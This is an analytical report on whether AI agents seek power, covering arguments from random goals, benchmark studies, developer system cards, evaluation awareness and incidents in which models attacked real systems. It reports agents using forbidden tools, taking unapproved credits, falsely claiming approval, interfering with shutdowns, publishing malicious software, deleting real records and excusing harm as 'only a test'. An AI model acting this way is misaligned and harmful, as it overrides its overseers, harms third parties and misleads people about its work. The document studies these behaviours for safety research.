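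The rest of the disagreement is mostly about how to use the word "power". Tarsney counts a wider range of lotteries as power and concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth. Gallow denies that having more choices is power in any natural sense and calls the thesis mostly false, but partly true. Neither claims that a random agent would probably try to disempower humanity.

In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say the question is still under investigation. They suggest that assuming more about an AI system's surroundings could yield stronger results. If people constantly destroyed and replaced AI systems and frustrated most of their goals, a desire for survival or power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe. In the terms used above, such systems would have poor prospects without power and so less to lose by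 seeking it. However, this argument requires showing that people will treat AI systems this badly.

### What random goals can say about trained systems

Treating a system's goals as random represents ignorance about them, but people know something about the systems they train. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a system's desires are random unless someone plans them carefully, but considers it a fair objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. Tarsney does not claim that real systems' goals will be close to random, and allows that their values might predictably make them uninterested in power.

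The reader who criticized independence went further, arguing that the only non-arbitrary probability distribution over goals is the one that actual training produces. Thorstad draws a similar lesson from Gallow's work under the heading "Nothing from nothing". In Thorstad's view, we can't conclude that AI systems will seek power in a troubling way without substantial assumptions about how people design them, how well they learn and what they learn from.

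Tarsney admits that no goal could be absolutely convergent if an agent might strongly dislike seeking power for its own sake. But an observer who knew nothing about the agent's goals would have to treat a liking for power as equally probable, so random agents might still seek power more often than not. This argument is sound as long as the observer knows nothing about those goals. If developers have trained a system to turn down power it doesn't need, and the training has had some effect, liking and disliking power are no longer equally probable.

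Some arguments that AI systems would seek power don't assume that their goals are random. *The Veto Variable* (2026), for example, derives a system's reason to stay switched on from its own goal, much as Omohundro did for the chess-playing robot.

Random agents are still useful for cases where training might have gone wrong in an unknown way. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent confident that training has given a system a goal that would lead it to decline extra power, but has no idea what the system's goal is if training failed to do this. If a random agent would take the power two times in three, the chance that this system takes it is 0.1 × 2/3, or about 7 per cent. Tarsney remarks that an even chance would be more than enough to worry about in the first superintelligent agent. A 7 per cent chance is far lower, but it could be worrying too.

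No theorem establishes the 90 per cent figure, and even the two-thirds figure requires more specific assumptions about the distribution of goals. Tarsney thinks the most interesting figure would be the chance that an agent seeks power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it worse off. Nobody has yet calculated that chance from well-supported assumptions. Gallow concludes that people will have to investigate empirically whether future AI systems are likely to have desires and, if so, which ones.

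## Controlled tests of current AI agents

Researchers can't yet read an AI system's desires, but they can give it an ordinary job and watch what it does when taking something off limits would help. These tests measure the agent's propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do. The agents that ran businesses were told to make money, but in most of the tests below the agent has some other task, so extra credits or access would be useful to it only as a means.

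### What a test has to rule out

Suppose an agent that manages a company's cloud computing moves 500 credits out of another team's budget. It may have done so because the credits would help with its task, as the argument from money to power predicts. But there are other possible explanations:

- *A hint*: the prompt told the agent to do whatever it takes, or mentioned the other team's credits for no obvious reason, and the agent took this as a request.
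- *Role-play*: the scenario resembled a story about a scheming computer, and the agent played the part.
- *Unclear instructions*: nobody said whether the agent could use the credits, or one instruction conflicted with another.
- *Awareness of the test*: the agent realized that the credits were not real. It might then behave better than usual, or worse because nobody would suffer.

Researchers can make hints, role-play and misunderstanding less likely by keeping the scenario dull, stating the rules clearly, and letting the agent find the temptation in its files. Awareness of being tested is harder to rule out, because an agent may notice a test without mentioning it.

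It also helps to run the same scenario several times with one thing changed. If an agent takes the credits only when they would help with its task, it probably takes them because they are useful. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied twelve features of an agent's surroundings, six strategic and six not, to measure how much each affects unsanctioned behaviour.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions two criticisms of research in this area. Researchers find bad behaviour by searching for it, so it is unclear how often it occurs in ordinary use. The behaviour also often has an innocent explanation, such as a misunderstanding.

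### Shutdown and unclear instructions

A 2025 dispute shows how much a model's instructions can matter. According to BlueDot, an organization that teaches AI safety, Palisade Research reported that several leading models sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. The tasks were simple maths problems, which made the result look alarming.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same setting. The researchers concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. It stopped resisting when they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority.

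This is good evidence that the model had no strong drive to keep running for its own sake. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because Omohundro's chess-playing robot resists being switched off only so that it can win games. But it suggests that the model's reason to keep running was weak, since one clear instruction outweighed it.

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by Yufei He and colleagues, tests language models in 76 scenarios about avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception and similar behaviour. A second language model judges whether each answer contains reasoning towards such behaviour. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to follow a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through the later stages of its training. Such reasoning appeared in 25 per cent of answers after the model had learned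 from example answers and in 38 per cent after it had learned which answers to prefer. In the last stage, developers rewarded the model for solving problems that a program could check, such as maths problems. The share reached 46 per cent early in this stage and fell to 12 per cent by the end.

If rewarding a model for success steadily encouraged it to seek power, the share should have kept rising. However, the figures are uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak, where random guessing would give about 50 per cent. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) cautions that the wording of the scenarios might also affect the scores. It treats differences of a few percentage points as no clear change, but the fall from 46 to 12 per cent is much larger. A model can also write about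 how a system might avoid shutdown without trying to avoid it, so later researchers gave models tools and recorded what they did.

### Agents under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models simulated jobs involving computer security, biology, chemistry, or the ability of AI systems to copy themselves and gain resources. In each of 5,874 scenarios, the agent had two tools that appeared able to finish the job. One was safe. The researchers had forbidden the other and explained the harm it would do. The safe tool failed every time the agent used it, while a series of twelve messages put growing pressure on the agent to finish.

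On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of scenarios before any of these messages arrived, and in 46.9 per cent by the end. By then, the rate was 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and 79.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the tool, the models answered "no" in more than 99 per cent of cases. This bears on Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o about curing cancer, because it shows that models can understand a rule well enough to state it and still break it when they have tools and a reason to.

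Many of them also seem to have reacted more to the tool's name than to its effects. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless name but kept the warning, the average rose from 46.9 to 64.2 per cent.

The agents faced six kinds of pressure, which allows a rough comparison between money and power. Messages about financial losses led to a rate of 49.0 per cent, and threats to replace or restrict the agent led to 45.3 per cent. Promises of greater influence, authority and access had the least effect, at 42.8 per cent. This is at most weak evidence that the agents did not value power for its general usefulness, because the differences are small and an agent with a single job had little use for more power after finishing it.

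These rates show what agents do when honest methods have failed and people keep demanding results. The later messages came from senior managers and board members, so some agents may have given in partly because they were used to obeying people in charge. A test needs less of this pressure to separate obedience from the pursuit of a useful means.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested AI agents in seven office jobs on a simulated computer with policy documents, logs and working tools. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that the agent could discover for itself. In one job, the agent had to stop a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran out. It could reduce the service's processor use and ask for an extension, or it could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval.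 A program checked the state of the computer afterwards, so the main results did not depend on anyone's interpretation of what the agent wrote.

Ten models went through each job three times in each of eight variants, making 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. The variants differed as follows:

| Variant | Official route | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
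| Shortcut forbidden | Open | 4 |
| Forbidden, with someone watching | Open | 6 |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | Open | 14 |
| Forbidden, task described as critical | Open | 4 |
| Forbidden, task critical, nothing carried over afterwards | Open | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | Open | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | Open | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden | Blocked | 37 |

The two variants with permission provide the most direct evidence for the third step of the argument, that agents tend to pursue what helps with their goals. Agents had the same permission in both, but took the shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it wasn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. A hint or a tendency to role-play should have affected both variants about equally, so usefulness seems to have been a cause of the behaviour.

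Even with permission, agents ignored a useful shortcut in 92 per cent of runs, probably because they didn't need it. They completed 98.9 per cent of the tasks when the official route was open. As with the satiable goals discussed earlier, an agent that can already do its job has little to gain from another team's credits.

Blocking the official route raised the number of runs in which agents took the shortcut from 4 to 37. In the other 173 runs, the agents declined or failed to take it, usually leaving the task unfinished. Some of the failures may reflect a lack of skill, because the block was harder to get around in some jobs than in others. In one run of the budget job, GPT-5.5 cut the service's costs as far as the rules allowed, found that it was still 500 credits short, and reported the problem. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 reached the same point and moved 500 credits from another team,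 saying that the finance department could sort it out later.

Telling agents that the task was critical made no difference. Their behavior depended on whether they had an acceptable way to finish, which fits Carlsmith's idea that a system compares a rogue option with its best alternative. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues explored this further with two Gemini models and the three jobs that had produced the most cases. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules, a clearer statement of the rule, and an official way to report the problem and count the job as done. These samples are small, but they suggest that some cases are easy to prevent.

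The models differed widely in how often they took the shortcut. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent. Together they account for 57 of the 86 cases, or 66.3 per cent. The next highest rate was 6.5 per cent, for Kimi K2.6, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. All ten models had the same shortcuts available, so the shortcuts' usefulness alone can't explain these differences. Much of the variation is presumably due to the models' training.

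A review of the records, done with the help of other language models, supported 83 of the 86 cases. Two of the three unsupported cases were the only ones for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had followed the official procedure and apparently triggered a faulty detector. In 74 of the 83 supported cases, the agent tried the official route before the shortcut, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the rules. Some agents then gave a false account of what they had done. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash told its user that the finance department had approved a transfer when it hadn't. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against people's wishes, and the false accounts may not all have been deliberate.

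The researchers also searched the agents' answers and readable reasoning for signs that the agents suspected a test. They found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs, and only one of those involved a shortcut. Agents may have had suspicions that they did not express, or that appeared only in reasoning the researchers couldn't read.

### Credits compared with staying in operation

The seven jobs provide a check on the fifth step, which extends the reasoning from money to other kinds of power. The *Instrumental Choices* website labels three jobs as being about resources and three as being about continuity, or keeping something running. Each group produced 42 cases in 720 runs. The resource cases came from the budget job (37), a job about a quota for shared processors (4) and one about a ledger (1). In the continuity cases, agents carried on with a software rollout despite a maintenance stop (19), interfered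 with the closure of a computer they were using (17) or interfered with the shutdown of a model's training run (6). The seventh job, about keeping notes for a later session, produced only 2 cases.

The equal totals suggest that these agents had no special attraction to money. They took credits or overrode a stop depending on which obstacle they faced, a shortage of credits or the stop. This supports a modest version of the fifth step, since the same reasoning seems to lead an agent to whichever kind of power its task requires.

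But the jobs within each group differ far more than the groups do. One job supplied 37 of the 42 cases about resources, so a different choice of jobs could easily have changed how the groups compared. The continuity jobs also match self-preservation only loosely, because a rollout or a training run is part of the agent's work and can stop without the agent stopping. The job about closing a computer comes closer, but it accounts for all three of the doubtful cases. No job tested whether an agent that had gained credits would go on to seek control over people, as Claude Fable 5 did over a competitor in the vending simulation.

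### Taking more than a task needs

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether models seek more power than their tasks need. An agent that moves exactly the 500 credits it is short of would not meet that description, even though it has broken a rule. The study made seven models the administrators of a simulated Linux computer and worked out the least access and the fewest resources that each task required. Anything beyond this minimum could count as power-seeking. The models carried out 2,800 routine tasks, ten at a time, with a record of their earlier successes and failures.

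A language model that acted as judge flagged 51 tasks. Human reviewers decided that 11 of these were harmless, which left 40, or 1.4 per cent. After a statistical correction for the judge's mistakes, the rates were:

| Model | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
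| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

The judge also scored five kinds of behaviour. Before correction, the average score was 2.38 per cent for changing the computer's set-up without permission, 0.87 per cent for acquiring resources, 0.34 per cent for self-preservation, 0.27 per cent for increasing its own autonomy and 0.25 per cent for concealment. Acquiring resources, the closest of the five to seeking money, was rare.

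Even the highest rate in the table is probably an overestimate. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one task it sometimes started another before it was assigned. It guessed what the new task involved and, in at least one run, invented a report that nobody wanted. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this behaviour to hallucination or a lack of ability, but they left it in the figures, even though an agent that exceeds its instructions by mistake is not trying to gain anything.

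Other parts of the method could make the rates too low. The correction assumes that the judge missed nothing in the 2,749 tasks it marked as harmless, although people reviewed only a sample of them. The researchers also told the judge not to count unnecessary administrator access where using it was standard practice. As a check, they instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power in 40 further runs, and the judge detected the power-seeking every time. This shows that the judge can recognize blatant cases, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can recognize subtle ones.

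In half of the runs, the researchers threatened to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. This did not make power-seeking more common overall. The judge flagged 1 per cent of tasks with the threat alone, and 2 per cent with neither the threat nor a warning about cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat. When its pass rate fell to 69 per cent, it said it wanted to get back above 70, and it sometimes returned to earlier tasks to fix them. This is a kind of self-preservation, but the model pursued it by doing more of its assigned work.

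The agents refused to stop much more often than they sought power. In some runs, the agent received a security alert with an instruction to abandon its task and a code it had been given at the start. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs and asked for better proof. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected between 60 and 70 per cent of the alerts as attempts to trick it, because they arrived as messages from a user. Azarm and colleagues had no other way to send Claude the alerts in the middle of a conversation, and they did not count the refusals as power-seeking. A careful employee might also distrust a sudden message that appeared to come from head office. The refusals are therefore poor evidence of a wish to keep running, though they would also have hindered someone with a genuine reason to stop the agent.

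### Why the rates differ so much

The main rates in these three studies run from about 1 to 47 per cent. They are rates of different things:

| Study | Situation | What counts as a case | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | The safe tool always fails and pressure grows | Using a forbidden tool at least once | 46.9% |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Office jobs, mostly with a working official route | Taking a shortcut | 5.1% |
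| Azarm and colleagues | Routine computer administration | Going beyond what the task requires | 1.4% |

The most important difference is probably whether an agent can do its job honestly. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took a forbidden shortcut 1.9 per cent of the time when the official route was open and 17.6 per cent of the time when it was blocked. In *PropensityBench*, the safe tool never worked, agents had up to 156 turns, and even one lapse counted against them. An agent with a 0.5 per cent chance of lapsing on each turn would have a better than even chance of doing so at least once in 156 turns.

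According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Mia Hopman and colleagues reported in March 2026 that agents rarely schemed in realistic scenarios where they could preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. The results were highly sensitive to short passages in the prompt that encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative. Hopman's team counted only the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, a narrower category than taking shortcuts, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

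The choice of scenarios can change the rate even for the same models. The two Gemini models took shortcuts in 17 per cent of all their runs in *Instrumental Choices*. In the follow-up on the three most tempting jobs, they took them in 72 per cent of runs where the official route was blocked and no reminder, clearer rule or way to report the problem had been added. The lower figure is a better guide to office work of this kind, but neither is an estimate of how often agents misbehave for real customers.

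Models also differ in persistence. Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record in *SysAdmin* partly because it gave up on difficult tasks after a few attempts, and it completed at most 43 per cent of its tasks in any condition. An agent that gives up early will seldom discover that more access would help. If developers made such a model more persistent, its rate could rise without any change in what it was willing to do.

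Despite these differences, a Gemini model had the highest rate in all three studies, although hallucination inflated its rate in one. This suggests that the results reflect the models as well as the scenarios.

### From small tasks to substantial power

The tests support the third step as a statement about a tendency. Agents sometimes pursue a means because it is useful, but a clear rule or an honest alternative usually prevents this. The tests provide much less evidence for the fourth step, that more is usually better. GLM-5.1 took only the 500 credits it was short of. In another run, Gemini 3 Flash ended with 580 credits against a projected shortfall of 80, so it may have taken more than it needed. Neither agent could have used a million credits, because a few hundred were enough to complete its task.

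Nearly all the tasks had a definite end of this kind. None of the agents had a broad goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible. Researchers also haven't varied final goals in the way needed to test the instrumental convergence thesis. A direct test would offer the same credits to agents with very different aims, some long-term and some without limit, and count how many took them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's pursuit of a useful means within one task does not show that agents with different final goals would pursue the same means.

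The tasks were also short. In *Instrumental Choices*, an agent had at most half an hour of working time and 160 messages, which left no room to build up a reserve and use it later. Azarm and colleagues suggest tests that last days or weeks, because control that an agent gains early could then add up.

The rewards were also small. Describing a task as critical doesn't give the agent more to gain, so the finding that higher stakes changed nothing concerns the importance of the task, not the size of the reward. Carlsmith's comparison with the billion-dollar cheque suggests that an agent that leaves 500 credits alone might still take a great deal of power if it were easy to get. This would be hard to test realistically, since few agents would believe that somebody had left them such an opportunity by accident.

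The models in *Instrumental Choices* included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have since released much more capable ones. It isn't clear whether the newer models would have higher or lower rates. Sehwag and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its use of forbidden tools, with a correlation of about 0.10. More capable agents will find more shortcuts, but they will also need fewer shortcuts because they can complete more tasks honestly. They may also be better at recognizing a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it recalled the research behind the vending simulation. A rate of zero would be less reassuring from a model that can do this than from GPT-5.5.

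## Power-seeking in developers' assessments and in real incidents

The controlled tests used short tasks and invented credits. Developers also watch their models do real work, and in 2026 several models broke into computers whose owners were not involved in the tests the models were taking.

### How often developers see overreach

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing its tests of the model and their results. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nor Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on power-seeking. OpenAI's card has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and respects warnings, and Anthropic's has one on attacks outside the scope of a task. A case of an agent taking access that nobody had offered could appear in any of these sections.

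Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. The closest figure to a rate of power-seeking comes from Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1. The model sometimes worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, and very rarely started other agents with their permission checks turned off. In some cases it overstated what the user had authorized. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

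A rate per completion will look smaller than a rate per task, because a task can take many completions and their small chances add up, as they did over the many turns in *PropensityBench*. If a completion is a single response and a long task takes 500 of them, a 0.01 per cent chance of overreach in each means an almost 5 per cent chance of at least one case. The monitoring figure is per completion and the rates in *SysAdmin* were per task, so comparing them does not show that Mythos 5.1 overreaches less often than the models in *SysAdmin*.

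OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks of the kind its staff give to Codex, its coding agent. It reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model called Sol. The rate for Sol is unknown, so GPT-6 Astra's rate could still be high. OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

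Outside reviewers have the same worry. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, both examined GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer, Apollo thought the model recognized tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often this happens. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's suspicion that it was being tested had shaped something it did. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

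If suspicion had prevented all misconduct in those 43 per cent of transcripts, and the tests were all equally tempting, the true rate of misconduct would be only about 1.75 times the measured rate (1/0.57). But a model probably finds the most tempting tests the most suspicious. The audits would then miss much more, because they would measure the model's ordinary behaviour mainly on tests that gave it little reason to misbehave.

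Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests undetected, but claims that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. In the September system card, Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in security tests.

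### What the models took

Anthropic has described four incidents, all of them in capture-the-flag exercises. In such an exercise, a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. One outside partner built all the exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it open, and nobody had told the models which systems they could attack. According to Anthropic, the following happened:

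- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and through one of them the model got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.
- An unreleased research model broke into accounts belonging to outsiders.
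- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

A fifth incident happened at UK AISI, which had deliberately given the models internet access. It ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. UK AISI found that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations without permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. UK AISI had switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks, and Mythos 5 also ran without such safeguards.

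Access to other people's computers is a form of power in Carlsmith's sense, because it would help with a wide range of objectives. Nobody had offered the models this access. It was much more power than another team's 500 credits, but far less than anyone would need to disempower humanity.

### Looking for money to find a flag

All of this seems to have served the assigned task, at least as the models understood it. In the clearest case, Mythos 5 looked for money because it needed an account to publish its software. The account required an email address, the email address required a phone number, and the phone number cost money. The model tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency. When both attempts failed, it found a free email service and continued.

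This case is closer to Bales's argument than anything in the business simulations, because Mythos 5's task had nothing to do with money. The model needed money only because of a plan it had made, much as the woman going to her sister's wedding needed ninety dollars. The case therefore supports both the claim that money helps with unrelated goals and the claim that agents pursue what helps them achieve their goals.

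This incident doesn't support the claim that more is better. Mythos 5 sought only enough money to buy a phone number, and a free service made the money unnecessary.

### Whether the models stopped

An agent with a definite task can, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, acquire a great deal of resources or access if it can't tell how close it is to finishing. An agent that needs 500 more credits can stop once it has them, but almost any further access might help an agent that is looking for a flag and can't tell which machine or file contains it. Opus 4.7's bulk download may have been just a thorough search, although it is harder to see how deleting records would help to find anything.

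Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned task, tried to work with other agents, or tried to conceal what had happened. A system building up power for later use would have had reason to hide its new access, so finding no concealment is moderately good evidence that the models were not doing this.

The research model stopped for a different reason. It had spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and had wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It ended the attack as soon as it realized its mistake. But when Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

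The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up altogether, which an agent with a strong drive to keep going would be unlikely to do. A working way to exit, like the one that reduced shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, might have prevented this incident. But Anthropic has examined the incident less closely than the other three.

### Simpler explanations

In July, Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models had often written in their reasoning that they believed this. Anthropic later withdrew the explanation, saying it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

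Anthropic had tested the explanation on Mythos 5 by restarting the model partway through the incident and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might harm someone, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single results from the incident, without the earlier context. They were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. These copies had the same abilities but were not in the middle of a task, so the task seems to have affected how the model interpreted the evidence.

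Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found much the same in simulated versions of the UK AISI challenge. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

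Some months earlier, Andon Labs had described something similar in the vending simulation, where Claude Fable 5 justified its misconduct to itself. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, the two findings probably reflect the same trait. This trait makes controlled tests harder to interpret, because an agent that writes "this is only a test" may be making an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the situation is simulated.

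Misunderstanding better explains what Opus 4.7 did. The model recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It was still reckless, since it almost never questioned its assumption, but a clear rule would have helped.

All these models had also been told to carry out some kind of cyberattack. A locksmith who breaks into the wrong house while testing a customer's locks has done something worse than misfiling a form, but his job already called for breaking in. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything.

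Another possibility is that training rewarded the models for finishing tasks, and they learned to keep going regardless of the consequences. Anthropic searched its training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Such reasoning occurred during training but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it. That finding does not cover persistence, which rewards for success could easily have strengthened.

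But an explanation based on reward is compatible with instrumental convergence. Rewards could explain why Mythos 5 was so determined to get the flag, but they would not by themselves explain why a model determined to get a flag would look for cryptocurrency. The usefulness of money explains that. If the reward explanation is right, we don't need to suppose that the model wants power for its own sake, but the argument from money to power never relied on that.

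### What incidents add to tests, and why they give no rate

The flaw in the exercises that created these temptations was accidental. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, far longer than the half-hour jobs in *Instrumental Choices*, so the models had time to make long plans, recover from setbacks and harm real people. Anthropic had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its tests before release. It had never tried an exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

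It has since built one. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. It is therefore uncertain whether they would behave better on the real internet, but researchers learned from the incidents which situation to test.

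An incident can show that something is possible, but estimating its rate also requires knowing how often it could have happened and didn't. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million. But almost none of those transcripts gave a model the same opportunity, and many came from tests unrelated to security. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs at UK AISI, or 21 per cent. Depending on what one counts, the rate could be one in 120 million, one in five or four in five.

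Even the figure from UK AISI describes a single challenge with the usual safeguards removed. Nine cases in 43 runs are consistent with a true rate for that challenge of anywhere between about 11 and 35 per cent. Anthropic's own incidents are a less informative sample still, because there were only seven runs, all in exercises from the same partner, and four of them were attacks by one model on one company.

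The count of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the fourth case. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from that reasoning that nobody real was at risk. Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. Those could be the only six cases, or OpenAI could have picked the most instructive from a much larger number.

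Outside investigators may be able to narrow this down. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, examine its four incidents, with access to transcripts from before and after them and interviews with staff. Calculating a useful rate would require counting the runs in which a model had real access, a task it could not finish within the rules, and something within reach that would help it do so.
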